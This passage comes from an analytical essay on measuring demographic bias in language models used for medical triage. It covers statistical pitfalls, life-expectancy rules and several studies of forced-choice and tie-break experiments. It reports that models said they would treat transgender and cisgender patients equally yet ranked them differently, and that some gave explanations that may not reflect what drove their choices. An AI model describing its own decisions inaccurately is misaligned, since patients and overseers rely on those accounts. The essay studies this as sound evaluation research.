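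Permitting a route leaves open whether a program may widen the gap along it. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, imagine a company whose past hiring gives women a 49% chance of a job and men a 51% chance. A program trained on this history hires everyone whose predicted chance is at least 50%, so it hires every man and no woman, and the 2-point gap becomes a 100-point one. *Weak* business necessity would permit only the original 2 points, while *strong* business necessity would also permit the amplification. The distinction matters a great deal in triage because a bed can't be divided between patients. Under the weak version, a hospital with two nearly equal patients would have to draw lots, perhaps weighted ones.

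### Two opposite errors

Suppose a hospital reviews a model's decisions about 1,000 white and 1,000 Black patients and finds this pattern, which uses the same rates as before:

| | White patients | Given treatment | Black patients | Given treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the feature | 600 | 480 (80%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| Without the feature | 400 | 80 (20%) | 600 | 120 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 | 560 (56%) | 1,000 | 440 (44%) |

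Suppose the treatment is an intensive-care bed and the feature is a good chance of survival. An analyst without survival estimates sees only the bottom row and reports a 12-point bias against Black patients. The rule is fair, but it looks unfair because the analysis left out a legitimate criterion, an error called *omitted-variable bias*.

Now suppose the treatment is a place on a transplant list, the feature is having a relative at home who can help with recovery, and this help makes no difference to how well transplants work. An analyst who controls for home support compares patients within each row, finds identical rates for Black and white patients, and reports no bias. But the rule has lowered Black patients' rate by 12 points for no medical reason. The legal scholar Ian Ayres calls this *included-variable bias*. Jackson uses social support in transplant listing as an example of a criterion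 that researchers might choose not to adjust for, because the disparity in support may itself be the problem.

The numbers are the same in both cases, so no statistical test on this table can tell them apart without outside knowledge about the feature. Kilbertus and colleagues prove the stronger result that, even when everyone agrees on the resolving variables, we cannot always determine from complete data on groups, features, outcomes and predictions whether a predictor discriminates, because two different causal diagrams can produce identical data.

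*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) quotes Ayres on *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. The company required a high-school diploma for promotion, a rule that excluded most Black employees and had little to do with the work. Controlling for diplomas in a regression would have shrunk the racial gap, even though the diploma rule was the policy being challenged. In a more extreme example, redlining, lenders refused mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, and an analyst who controlled for neighbourhood would have found no racial discrimination.

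The choice of controls can reverse a study's conclusion. The Harvard Law Record's *ayres uncovers hidden bias in racial stats* reports a talk in which Ayres dropped suspect controls from one analysis. A *t*-statistic measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, and researchers usually look for a value of at least about 2. For the effect on Hispanic people, it rose from 1.54 to 7.62 when the controls were dropped.

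Jung and colleagues propose controlling only for the estimated chance of the outcome that the decision is supposed to be about. They estimate that chance from all the available information, then compare people with equal estimates. In the transplant example, help at home would not change the estimated chance of success, so the 12-point gap would remain visible. If help improved the chance slightly, the method would not count a slight preference for patients who have it as bias. They tried this on 2.2 million police stops in New York. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon, and the gap was much larger than in a regression that included every control.

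The method needs an outcome that everyone trusts, and it can still miss unrecorded factors. Plecko and Bareinboim studied intensive-care patients in Boston, using a score for the risk of dying in hospital or staying more than ten days. The half with the highest scores would stay in the most acute unit. Black patients were less likely to qualify than white patients with the same recorded age, organ failure and diagnosis. The paper describes this direct effect as purely one of race. However, the patients' real outcomes showed the same direct effect, so unrecorded illness may account for some of it.

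American rules for allocating kidneys gave priority to patients whose tissue antigens closely matched the donor's, and people disputed whether this criterion was legitimate. In *Unequal Racial Access to Kidney Transplantation*, Ayres, Dooley and Gaston (1993) argued that matching reduced Black patients' access to kidneys from deceased donors while its medical benefits were disappearing. Controlling for match quality would have hidden this loss of access, but an analysis that left it out would have treated a medical rule as mere prejudice. How much of the disparity the rule could justify depended on how much longer well-matched kidneys lasted, which changed as drugs improved.

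Experiments on language models avoid much of this trouble because the researcher writes the whole file, which rules out differences in, for example, an unrecorded blood test. The model can still infer different things about the patients that the file doesn't state.

### A man and a woman of 60

Life expectancy is the hardest case, because the criterion has serious defenders and the group label helps predict it. Suppose a man and a woman, both 60, need the same hospital bed. Each has a 60% chance of surviving with it and no chance without it, and the hospital gives it to whoever has the longer life expectancy.

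*United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) calculates how long people would live if the death rates of 2024 lasted for the rest of their lives. On average, a woman of 60 has 24.9 years left and a man of 60 has 22.1. Suppose each has a 60% chance of surviving intensive care, and survivors live as long as everyone else (they probably don't). The woman's expected gain is then 0.6 × 24.9 = 14.9 years and the man's is 0.6 × 22.1 = 13.3, so she gets the bed. To match her expected gain, he would need a 67.6% chance of survival, so she would still get the bed if his chance were 65% and hers 60%.

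A counterfactual swap would show the rule to be biased against men, because changing "man" to "woman" changes who gets the bed, which counts as a direct effect of sex. The method of Jung and colleagues can find no bias. With years of life as the outcome and sex among the predictors, it would estimate more years for the woman, control for that difference and find no remaining disparity. *Causal Fairness Analysis* never permits a direct effect of sex, but the later definition in *Mind the Gap* lets the analyst permit one. These approaches differ on whether a patient's sex may be used to estimate how long that patient will live.

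The averages also hide a lot of overlap between men and women. If the patients' remaining years follow the tables, a man of 60 outlives a woman of 60 in about 42% of randomly chosen pairs, yet the rule always gives the woman the bed.

### Race and nationality

The same life tables give these averages for years of life remaining:

| Group | At birth | At 60 | At 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 81.4 | 24.9 | 9.9 |
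| Men | 76.5 | 22.1 | 8.6 |
| Asian | 85.8 | 28.1 | 11.6 |
| Hispanic | 81.8 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| White | 78.9 | 23.3 | 9.2 |
| Black | 74.8 | 21.8 | 9.4 |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 71.1 | 22.3 | 11.0 |

A life-years rule that used race would put Black patients last at 60. A Black patient would need a 77% chance of survival to draw level with an Asian patient who had a 60% chance. At 80, the Black patient would beat the white one. The Black–white gap is 4.1 years at birth but only 1.5 at 60, so a model that applied the familiar figures for newborns to older patients would exaggerate it badly. (The figures for older Asian, Hispanic and American Indian people also rest partly on statistical modelling, because reliable Medicare data were not available.)

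Which patient has the longer life expectancy depends on which averages the hospital uses. A 60-year-old white man can expect to live another 23.3 years and a Black woman of the same age 21.8 if the averages are by race alone. If they are by race and sex, her figure rises to 23.5 years and his falls to 21.9.

Nationality is an even worse guide. Life expectancy at birth is more than 20 years longer in Japan than in Nigeria, but national figures reflect the hospitals and infections where people live, so they are of little use for predicting how long a Nigerian citizen who has spent 30 years in Boston will live. Much of the gap also comes from deaths in childhood, so it is smaller for patients who have already reached 60.

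The model that Gandhi and Balas studied was not maximising years of life, because life expectancy could explain only some of its preferences. It favoured women and Asian patients, as a life-years rule would, but it also favoured Black and Indigenous patients, although both groups have fewer years left at 60 than white people. With listing order balanced, Gandhi and Balas estimate that it would choose an Indigenous patient over a white one 80.7% of the time. On the same basis, it would choose a patient with a high-status job over one in hourly service work only 30.5% of the time, although people in better jobs tend to live longer.

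### For and against group averages

*Statistical discrimination* is economists' term for judging an individual by a group average without hostility to the group. Its defenders can say that all prognosis works this way, since a patient's chance of survival at a given organ-failure score is the survival rate of earlier patients with similar scores. Leaving out a group attribute can also be unfair. Jung and colleagues note that women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a risk estimate that ignores sex overstates women's risk. In the bed example, ignoring sex would save fewer years of life on average.

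Opponents reply that race and sex are crude stand-ins for things a doctor could find out. Arias and colleagues say the sex gap widened between 1900 and 1975 because of heart disease and lung cancer among men, largely because men took up smoking earlier and in greater numbers. A man who never smoked would lose the bed partly because other men smoked. The American Society of Transplantation's *racial bias in clinical tools and impact on organ transplantation* calls race an unreliable proxy for significant disease, and criticises kidney-function formulas that included a separate coefficient for Black patients.

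One objection is that counting the effects of bad housing and poor care disadvantages the same people twice. Better data would not answer it. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) discusses work by Bohren, Hull and Imas, who separate direct discrimination from *systemic* discrimination, which a person carries over from earlier stages of life. An accurate prediction can pass on all of the systemic discrimination. The objection also applies to individual estimates, since bad housing or poor care may have contributed to a patient's lung damage. It would therefore rule out counting survival chances at all, so anyone who still wants to count them cannot rely on it.

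The case for using group averages is strongest when nothing else is known about the patient and the groups differ a lot. Doctors usually know far more about a patient than race or sex. If two patients are otherwise equal, a difference of 1.5 years between group averages is a weak reason to let one of them die when the hospital could draw lots.

### What "equal prognosis and equal benefit" rules out

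Researchers often try to rule out all these inferences by adding a sentence to the prompt. If it says that the patients have the same prognosis and would benefit equally, and the model treats this as true, then a longer life expectancy cannot be the reason it picks the woman. Her sex may still affect the choice for another reason, such as compensating for past disadvantage. The sentence is also ambiguous, because "benefit" could mean years of life or relief from suffering, and it may or may not include benefits to the patient's children.

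Models readily fill in details that a prompt leaves open. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o mini to play a shopper and varied only the price in the prompt, from zero to twice the normal price, for 40 groceries. Higher prices also raised the model's estimates of what the shopper had paid last time and what rival products cost. The simulated shopper's willingness to buy rose and then fell as prices increased, while 991 human respondents bought less. Changing "man" to "woman" in a triage case could alter a model's other assumptions about the patient just as much.

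A model may also treat the stated equality as a rough estimate. Suppose the prompt gives both 60-year-olds 20 more years of life, and the model in effect puts 80% of the weight on that figure and 20% on the average for the patient's sex. The woman's estimate is then 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 24.9 = 21.0 years, and the man's is 20.4. This is a sensible way to treat an uncertain figure, and the resulting difference is tiny. But if the model must name one patient and always picks the one with the higher estimate, it will pick the woman every time.

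A researcher can check for this by making the stipulation more specific, for example by writing that each patient's own test results, not averages for their age or sex, indicate a 60% chance of survival and 20 further years of life. If the preference for women shrinks, assumptions about life expectancy probably contributed to it. If the preference stays the same, those assumptions become a less likely explanation.

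However, Gui and Toubia found that giving the model more background on the shopper fixed only part of the problem, and that details such as rival products then mattered more than they would to a real shopper. They got better results by telling the model how the experiment worked, including what was being varied. That suits a simulation of grocery shopping, but in a bias test it would tell the model that race or sex is under examination, and the model might then choose differently than it would in a hospital.

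## Experiments with patients who are clinically equal

One way to look for group bias is a *tie-break test*. The experimenter describes two patients in *clinical equipoise*, which here means that no clinical fact favours either of them, and asks the model who should be treated. If Ms Reed and Ms Lane have the same illness, the same chance of survival and the same amount to gain, accepted criteria don't favour either patient. Over many pairs of one Black and one white patient, a model that follows only those criteria should choose each group about equally often. In 1,000 independent choices, either group's share would rarely fall outside 47% to 53% by chance alone.

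A consistent preference beyond that range must come from something other than the accepted criteria, though not necessarily from race itself. The model may be choosing by position, which the experimenter can check by showing each pair in both orders. It may also have inferred a difference in need that the prompt failed to rule out, which is much harder to check.

Forcing a model to choose between equal patients magnifies any preference it has. Suppose a model would recommend a coin toss in nine ties out of ten when allowed to, and favour the Black patient in the tenth. Black patients would get 55% of the beds. If the prompt forbids coin tosses and the model follows the same slight preference in every tie, they would get all of them. The share of ties a group wins is also a poor measure of how much survival benefit the model would give up to favour that group. A model that favours the Black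 patient in every tie might choose the other patient as soon as that patient's chance of survival was one percentage point higher.

### 30,618 forced choices

Gandhi and Balas ran their test on 8 October 2025, using the model OpenAI then offered as gpt-5-chat-latest. They told the model that both patients had identical clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit. The seven scarce resources were a place with a complex-care team, a home-monitoring programme, intensive support from a social worker, an early specialist appointment, fast-track mental health care, a grant for rehabilitation technology and a financial support package from a hospital foundation. None was an intensive-care bed or an organ, so the results concern access to services more than life-and-death decisions.

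The patients varied in eight attributes: age, gender, race, grooming, occupation, connection to the hospital's leadership, public profile and history of donating to the hospital. Every combination of these attributes' values gives 8,748 patients. Gandhi and Balas shuffled them into 4,374 pairs for each resource, for 30,618 choices in all. The model chose one patient from each pair and scored both patients' priority from 0 to 100.

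The table gives the main results. The points are changes from an even chance, averaged over the two listing orders.

| Patient | Compared with | Odds ratio | Choice rate (points) | Priority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | 16.48 | +30.7 | +16.9 |
| Black | White | 8.07 | +16.3 | +12.9 |
| Asian | White | 4.83 | +12.8 | +9.3 |
| Non-binary | Man | 3.72 | +10.0 | +8.2 |
| Woman | Man | 2.35 | +6.8 | +6.1 |
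| Dishevelled | Casually dressed | 1.93 | +3.8 | +5.4 |
| Aged 30 | Aged 60 | 1.06 | +0.4 | +1.3 |
| Aged 90 | Aged 60 | 0.23 | −8.9 | −5.1 |
| Unemployed | Hourly service worker | 0.68 | −2.6 | −1.7 |
| High-status job | Hourly service worker | 0.064 | −19.5 | −16.7 |
| Friend of hospital leader | No connection | 0.12 | −19.4 | −13.2 |
| Major donor | Non-donor | 0.092 | −18.0 | −16.3 |
| Large public following | Not publicly known | 0.15 | −16.1 | −10.5 |

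Sampling error can't explain effects this large. For Black patients, the 95% confidence interval on the odds ratio is 7.32 to 8.90. Among the choices, only the difference between 30-year-olds and 60-year-olds could plausibly be due to chance.

These results come from a regression, though, not a counterfactual swap. Gandhi and Balas threw out any pair that differed in fewer than two attributes, so the model never chose between two patients who differed only in race. With random pairing, two patients differ in more than five of the eight attributes on average. The regression separates the effect of race from that of the other attributes, but it assumes that being Black matters equally whether the patient is a banker or unemployed. With so many balanced combinations, this is a reasonable way to estimate an average effect, but it doesn't show whether the effect is much stronger for some kinds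 of patient than for others.

When Gandhi and Balas repeated identical prompts, an average of 92.9% of the answers matched the most common one, so the preference is not random noise. But a model that always picked Patient A would score 100%, so repeatability does not show why the model chose as it did.

The priority scores are more informative. Gandhi and Balas's model treated the patients as unequal, despite the instructions. It gave the chosen patient the higher score in 95.1% of comparisons, and it scored Black patients about 13 points above comparable white ones. Since it gave the choice and the scores in a single answer, it may have fitted the scores to the choice. The scores were also much less stable than the choices. Their standard deviation over repeated runs averaged about a fifth of the mean, so the score of a patient who averaged 70 would vary by about 15 points either way, which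 is more than the average gap between Black and white patients. The models in the nursing study by Li and colleagues instead gave both candidates the same score and then always named the first.

### What position does to the effect of race

The earlier example of Reed and Lane assumed that the model picks Patient A, the first-listed of two identical patients, at odds of 16 to 1. A preference that strong can make an odds ratio of 8 amount to a difference of only 16 percentage points.

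The model chose A in 76.6% of all comparisons, which corresponds to odds of 3.3 to 1, much lower than the odds in that illustration. With a position effect that small, being Black would have raised the choice rate by 34 points. The higher odds are still compatible with the overall rate because most pairs differed in many ways. When Patient A was a hedge fund manager and a major donor, and Patient B was an Indigenous cleaner, the descriptions often outweighed the order, which pulled the overall rate for A down towards 50%. Order would have mattered much more between two patients who were otherwise alike.

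No single position effect fits every row of the table. Odds of 16 to 1 would predict a fall of 24.5 points for patients with high-status jobs, but the reported fall is 19.5. The rate for Patient A varied from 61.2% to 87.4% between resources, and 13 of the 17 attribute effects differed in strength depending on whether the patient was A or B.

A hospital that noticed only the position effect might reword the prompt until the model treated A and B alike. If the effect of race stayed the same, the model would then choose Black patients over comparable white patients 89% of the time, up from 66%, because the position effect had been hiding most of its racial preference.

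### Needs the prompt did not equalise

The instructions made *clinical* need equal, but at least three of the resources meet needs that are partly social or financial. A hedge fund manager can buy rehabilitation equipment without a grant. Hospital charities commonly consider what applicants can afford, so a model that gives the financial support package to the hourly worker is roughly applying a means test. That would explain why the odds ratio for a high-status job was 0.014 for that package, compared with 0.064 overall.

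This reading does not fully explain the results, because high-status patients lost out even over the early specialist appointment. The prompt stated that both patients would benefit equally, which settled the matter. An ethics committee might still, after some discussion, give reasons for favouring the other patient: rich patients can often pay to be seen sooner elsewhere, a friend of the hospital's director can ring the director, and a hospital has good reason to avoid appearing to favour its donors.

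The financial explanation fits the results for race less well. The description already stated each patient's occupation, although people in the same job can have very different savings. If the model had used race mainly to estimate wealth, the effect should have been largest for the financial package. Instead, it was largest for fast-track mental health care, where the odds ratio for Black patients was 14.17. The lowest odds ratio, for the specialist appointment, was still 5.82, and that is one of the most purely medical of the seven. The model therefore still favored Black patients where money mattered least, though it may have been inferring other things from race, such as worse past access to care.

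A better version of the test would specify that both patients have the same income and savings, and that neither can get the resource anywhere else. It would also include a resource such as an intensive-care bed, which nobody can buy privately in an emergency. If the penalty for a high-status job disappeared but the preference for Black patients remained, the two effects would need different explanations.

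### Neutrality or priority for the disadvantaged

On a strict view of clinical neutrality, every effect in the table should be zero. It makes no difference that the model reversed the usual pattern, in which rich and well-connected patients get faster treatment. A white cleaner who loses an appointment because of race has grounds for complaint even if bankers have been treated faster elsewhere.

*Prioritarians* hold that a benefit matters more morally the worse off its recipient is. Gandhi and Balas acknowledge that some of the model's preferences look more defensible on this view. Several results do fit it: the model favoured Black, Indigenous and dishevelled patients and penalised executives, donors and friends of the leadership. Even the low rate for 90-year-olds can be made to fit, since they have already lived longer than most people do.

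Unemployed patients lost to hourly service workers, although a rule that helped whoever had least would put them first. Such a rule also does not obviously explain why Asian patients came so far ahead of white ones, since Asian Americans have the longest life expectancy of any group in the national life tables. The pattern looks more like a penalty for privilege, plus a preference for racial minorities, than a consistent attempt to find the worse-off patient. Surgeons were also penalised, with an odds ratio of 0.095, although they might seem to have a claim based on their usefulness to others. Chief executives were penalised more heavily, with an odds ratio of 0.043.

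Even someone who wants to favour disadvantaged patients has to decide by how much. *Lottery or Triage?* presents weighted lotteries, like Pittsburgh's for remdesivir, as a promising way to reduce health disparities. If a deprived patient had 1.25 tickets to the other patient's one, she would win 55.6% of the time. The model favoured Black patients 66.3% of the time, which is equivalent to nearly two tickets against one, and Indigenous patients 80.7% of the time, equivalent to more than four against one. A hospital that adopted those weights would have to publish and defend them, and in the United States it would face the legal objections to using race at all. Gandhi and Balas worry mainly that nobody chose these weights or could review them.

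### An earlier result in the opposite direction

GPT-4, a much older OpenAI model, showed the opposite tendency. In *Inherent Bias in Large Language Models*, Ayoub, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2024) had it simulate doctors who could save only one patient. The patients all had a similar chance of surviving the acute illness. The researchers wrote 13 questions and ran each 1,000 times. When the prompt didn't specify the doctor's own background, the simulated doctors favoured white, male and young patients.

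When the prompt did describe the doctor, GPT-4 usually chose patients who resembled the doctor. Female doctors typically preferred women, though they still preferred white patients. Democratic doctors favoured Black patients and women, and Republican doctors favoured white patients and men. These choices may not all reflect GPT-4's own preferences, because a model playing a Republican doctor is partly predicting how such a doctor would behave, and it could do this, accurately or not, without any lean of its own. The results for doctors with no stated background are therefore fairer to compare with later studies.

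The reversal between GPT-4 and gpt-5-chat-latest may reflect a change in how OpenAI trains its models, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to tell. Ayoub and colleagues asked about saving lives, while Gandhi and Balas asked about access to services. One prompt set up a character and the other gave instructions to a decision system. "Similar" chances of survival also leave more room for inference than "identical" ones. To isolate the change in the model, someone would have to put the same questions to both. Together, the studies show that models may treat clinically equal patients differently, and that the group one model favors is a poor guide to which group another will favor.

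### Transgender patients with and without symptoms

The group favoured can also change within a single model. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026) asked seven models which of two patients should go first in the queue at various clinics. One patient was transgender and the other *cisgender* (having a gender identity that matches the sex recorded at birth). At first the models saw only each patient's name, age, sex assigned at birth and gender identity. Each of the 100 pairs appeared in both orders, so a tendency to pick the patient listed first or second could not favour either group.

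The two OpenAI models and the two Google models put transgender patients first significantly more often for HIV care, tests for sexually transmitted infections and mental health crises. For gynaecology and breast care, most models put cisgender patients first. When asked directly, all seven models had answered that they would treat the two patients equally.

The models more likely used identity to guess at need than acted out of a general hostility to transgender people, which would not produce this pattern. Hirsch and colleagues found that the models tended to pair negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", yet several of the same models moved transgender patients to the front of the queue in a mental health crisis. GPT-4o justified one mental health decision by saying that transgender people often face particular difficulties and barriers to care, and a gynaecology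 decision by describing cisgender women as the clinic's typical patients. These explanations may not reflect what drove the choices, but they match the pattern well.

The gynaecology decision is poor medical reasoning. A transgender man in the queue for a transvaginal ultrasound is presumably there because he needs one, and the fact that most patients who need the scan are cisgender women has no bearing on how urgent his case is.

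The prompts also left the model to guess at clinical need. One told it to choose who should have a mastectomy first "based on urgency and clinical factors" but gave no clinical factors. The patients' conditions were therefore unknown rather than equal, and a model that has to go by urgency will use whatever the file contains to estimate it. This weakens Hirsch and colleagues' claim that any departure from an even split reveals demographic bias. An uneven split shows that the model uses demographic facts, but some of that use could come from a reasonable, if mistaken, attempt to follow the instructions.

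The second version of the experiment answers most of this objection. A doctor listed ten symptoms for each clinic and marked each as high or low urgency, and both patients in a pair received randomly drawn symptoms of the same level. Two symptoms marked "high urgency" may not be equally urgent, but random assignment should keep the difference from consistently favouring either group. The leans shrank but kept the same general direction, so missing information explains only part of the original lean.

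A study of emergency police calls found a similar but sharper pattern. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) had 11 models set the priority of calls in 15 situations, changing the religious appearance, gender or race of the people involved. In six situations that described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage-taking, the demographic details had almost no effect on any model. All the measurable bias came from the other nine, in which the threat was unclear. Tie-break tests use only cases of this second kind, in which the facts don't settle the decision, so their results should not be extended to cases in which one patient is plainly sicker.

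### Allowing the model to draw lots

All three medical experiments required the model to choose a patient, although a lottery is the standard ethical answer to a true tie. *Lottery or Triage?* notes that ethicists have defended lotteries as fairer than first come, first served or referral by a clinician. Gandhi and Balas acknowledge that leaving out this option probably exaggerated the preferences they found.

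Experimenters have a practical reason to leave out a balanced option, since models may always choose it. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), a study of altruism, models could favour themselves, favour another person or take a balanced option. Every model took the balanced option every time. The researchers removed it because a test on which all the answers are the same cannot distinguish between models. The forced-choice version does distinguish between them, but it measures what they choose when the answer they all preferred is unavailable.

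The most thorough medical evidence comes from a study of blame, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026). It described two candidates for one kidney who were identical except that Patient B had smoked, drunk heavily or abused drugs. B had since stopped, and the prompt gave both patients the same prospect of recovery and life expectancy. The models could choose Patient A, Patient B or "decide randomly". Across 19 configurations of 12 models (some ran both with and without extended reasoning), they chose "decide randomly" 82.6% of the time. In the original experiment, 67.6% of human participants gave the kidney to Patient A.

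The wording of the option made little difference as long as it meant an equal chance. In a rerun, five of the models chose "decide randomly" 79.3% of the time, "leave it to chance" 77.8% and "flip a coin" 73.5%. They chose "decline to choose" less often, 59.1% of the time, so some of the models' answers reflected support for a lottery rather than just reluctance to answer.

The format of the experiment had a larger effect. In the main experiment, each model worked through many versions of the case in one conversation and rated the fairness of judging patients by their behaviour. When Hosseini and colleagues asked the allocation question on its own, the share of random choices dropped from 83% to 64%. The lower figure is probably closer to what a hospital would see, because a hospital would ask about one pair of patients without first discussing 17 others.

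Models also differed a lot. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose Patient A and never the lottery. GPT-5.4-mini gave the kidney to Patient B, the former smoker or drinker, in about a fifth of its answers. Claude Haiku 4.5, without extended reasoning, chose the lottery every time for kidneys and for a lung cancer drug, but for hip replacements it chose Patient A 85% of the time. The hip prompt said that smoking raised the risk of infection and slow healing after surgery, which is a medical reason to prefer the non-smoker. A model that reserves lotteries for real ties should behave this way, but most of the other models still chose at random in the hip case.

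Models offered a lottery don't always use it when a choice is hard. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), they rarely chose a coin toss between patients who differed in features such as age, general health or number of dependents.

Hosseini and colleagues varied patients' past behaviour, but a model whose choices don't depend on a patient's smoking might still choose by race. They also always offered a third option, so they did not measure what the same models would do without one. An experiment on group bias would have to give the same Black and white patients to the same model twice, once with a lottery available and once without. The closest experiment is The Stochastic Parrot's *The Lifeboat Test* (2026), a machine-run exercise in which 22 models mostly answered "random" when they could. When the prompt banned chance, they saved boats labelled white least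 often, although 310 of the 990 replies under the ban were unusable.

How much a lottery option would reduce the gap between groups depends on whom the model picks when it doesn't choose the lottery. Suppose a model picks the Black patient in two thirds of forced choices. When offered a lottery, it chooses the lottery in 64% of ties and splits the rest two to one as before. The Black patient is then selected 32% of the time by lottery and 24% by the model's choice, or 56% in all, down from 67%. But if the model picks a patient only when its preference is strong, and those patients are all Black, the total is 68%, about the same as without the lottery. A study that offers a lottery therefore has to report how the remaining choices split as well as how often the model chose the lottery.

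## Experiments that set a clinical advantage against age, dependents or income

An experimenter can measure how much health a model would give up for a preference by giving one patient a known clinical advantage, then adding a social detail that might favour the other. Suppose Ms Reed has an 85% chance of successful treatment and Ms Lane has an 82.5% chance, but Lane looks after a disabled brother. If the model picks Reed when the brother isn't mentioned and Lane when he is, being a carer outweighs a 2.5-percentage-point difference in the chance of success. The experimenter can then lower Lane's chance until the model picks Reed again, which gives a rough estimate of the largest difference the detail can outweigh.

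### Half a year of healthy life

Gibson and colleagues ran a version of this experiment between March and May 2026 on GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5. Person A always had an 85% chance of success and Person B had either 82.5% or 78.75%, with about 20 QALYs at stake for each. The gap in expected benefit is 0.5 QALYs when Person B's chance is 82.5%, which is the case described earlier. When it is 78.75%, Person B's expected benefit falls to 0.7875 × 20 = 15.75 QALYs, against 17 for Person A, a gap of 1.25.

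The smaller gap is slight, but a hospital that chose Person B in 1,000 such cases would have 25 fewer successful treatments and lose about 500 QALYs. The gap also depends on how the word "about" is read, since the two patients' expected benefits would be equal if Person B stood to gain 20.6 QALYs instead of 20.

The model had instructions to keep its recommendations "evidence-based, defensible, and focused on relevant clinical considerations". In one version, both patients would get treatment and the model advised who should go first. In the other, only one treatment slot remained. The model divided a probability between the two patients. It then received one more message with a contrasting detail about each, for example that Person A had no dependents and Person B was a primary caregiver, and answered again.

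The eight details were caregiving, parenthood, lower-income background, minority background, first-generation status, military service, sex and older age. Combining these with two levels of stakes and two clinical gaps gave 32 conditions, and Gibson and colleagues ran each model 20 times in each condition. They recorded how far Person B's probability moved and how often it *flipped*, meaning it rose from 50% or less to above 50%.

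Caregivers, parents and people from lower-income backgrounds gained in all four models, while older adults tended to fare worse than younger ones. Sex made no meaningful difference in any model, and the results for veterans and first-generation status were mixed. GPT-5-mini switched its choice to the caregiver in 81% of runs and to the lower-income patient in 64%, while GPT-5.2 never switched in more than about 20% of runs under any combination of conditions. DeepSeek V4 Flash's probabilities moved furthest, but it switched to the caregiver only 19% of the time because the caregiver's probability had often started well below 50%. A hospital that chose the patient with the higher probability would notice GPT-5-mini's preference far more than DeepSeek's.

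Models' unstated guesses about life expectancy don't explain this pattern well. Women gained nothing even though they live longer than men on average, while people on low incomes, who tend to die younger, gained a lot. Older age may be an exception, because a model may doubt that an older adult would really gain 20 good years.

Models switched less often when the clinical gap was wider. GPT-5-mini averaged 81% across the two gaps, so it must have switched to the caregiver in at least 62% of runs even at the wider gap of 1.25 QALYs. In earlier trial runs with gaps of 2.5 and 5 QALYs (success rates of 72.5% and 60% for Person B), models seldom switched. If those runs are a guide, GPT-5-mini treated being a caregiver as worth more than 6 percentage points of success but less than about 12. Raising the stakes from scheduling to the last treatment slot made only a small difference, and the direction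 varied by model.

Gibson and colleagues also tested four other models in the condition most likely to produce a shift. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed no shift for caregivers or lower-income patients, and GPT-5.4-mini showed a slight shift for caregivers. These were quick checks on two details, so they don't establish that those models are unaffected in general, but they show that the effect was not universal even in early 2026. Newer models have since superseded the four in the main experiment.

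### Mirror cases, empty messages and loaded words

Person B was always listed second and always had the worse clinical prospects, so the models might just have been evening out their first answer when asked again. Gibson and colleagues tested this by attaching the same details to Person A. GPT-5-mini moved towards Person A in all 32 conditions, Kimi K2.5 in 23, DeepSeek V4 Flash in 18 and GPT-5.2 in 13. GPT-5-mini was clearly responding to the details rather than the position. The evidence for GPT-5.2 is much weaker, which fits its smaller shifts in the main experiment.

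They also sent second messages that contained no useful information. One gave the patients odd and even case numbers, another stated that there was no further clinical information, and a third repeated the case word for word. None measurably shifted any model's decisions.

Loaded wording made a large difference for some patient details. When "lower-income" became "disadvantaged" and the minority patient came from a "marginalized" background, GPT-5-mini switched to Person B in more than 88% of runs. All four models moved further towards the minority patient under the loaded wording than under the neutral one. For caregivers, adding "with significant family responsibilities" changed little overall, perhaps because the plain word already implies them. Loaded wording can also add information, although Gibson and colleagues treat it as the same information in different words. Calling someone marginalized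 asserts that others have wronged them, so a model that responds more strongly may be responding to a stronger reason.

### Revising an answer and answering afresh

In all of these runs, the model could see its first answer when it gave its second. Gibson and colleagues then gave each model the complete case, including the social detail, in a new conversation, using the low-stakes version with the 0.5 gap. GPT-5-mini's preferences almost disappeared. The table shows how much each detail raised its rate of recommending Person B, in percentage points.

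| Detail about Person B | Revising a visible answer | Answering afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Primary caregiver | +81 | +2.5 |
| Lower-income background | +64 | +2.5 |
| Minority background | +45 | +5 |

Revising produced a larger shift towards Person B than answering afresh in 11 of the 16 comparisons where the two methods measurably differed. Answering afresh produced the larger shift in the other five. Four of those five came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which seems to have stuck to its first answer when it could see it.

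Gibson and colleagues suspect that when a question is repeated with an added detail, such as that one patient is a caregiver, models treat the addition as a hint that the detail should matter. The hint can't be enough by itself, because adding an odd case number in the same way doesn't change the models' decisions. The detail must also be something that people might accept as a reason.

Patient records fill up gradually, so a hospital could get one recommendation if a social worker's note arrives after the model's first answer and another if the note was there from the start. A single test could also have shown that GPT-5-mini's answers strongly favored caregivers or that they barely did, and either result would have been accurate for the procedure used.

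### Fourteen choices over one kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?*, which Dickerson and colleagues presented at the FAccT conference on fairness in computing in June 2026, compared models with people. It tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three versions of Gemini (1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro), DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Newer models have replaced all nine.

Each of 14 questions described two patients by age, number of dependent children and daily alcoholic drinks before diagnosis. Nine pairs differed in one of these features and five in more than one. According to the prompt, the operation is almost always successful and the patient who doesn't get it will probably die within a year. The prompt gave no individual survival estimates, so the clinical advantage is only implied. A model that picks an 18-year-old over a 55-year-old may be counting years of life or may favour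 youth for its own sake, and its answers to these questions don't show which.

Each model answered the set 60 times. When the patients differed only in age or drinking, models and people mostly agreed, favouring the younger patient and the lighter drinker, but they disagreed about children. The table shows how often four of the models chose Patient B.

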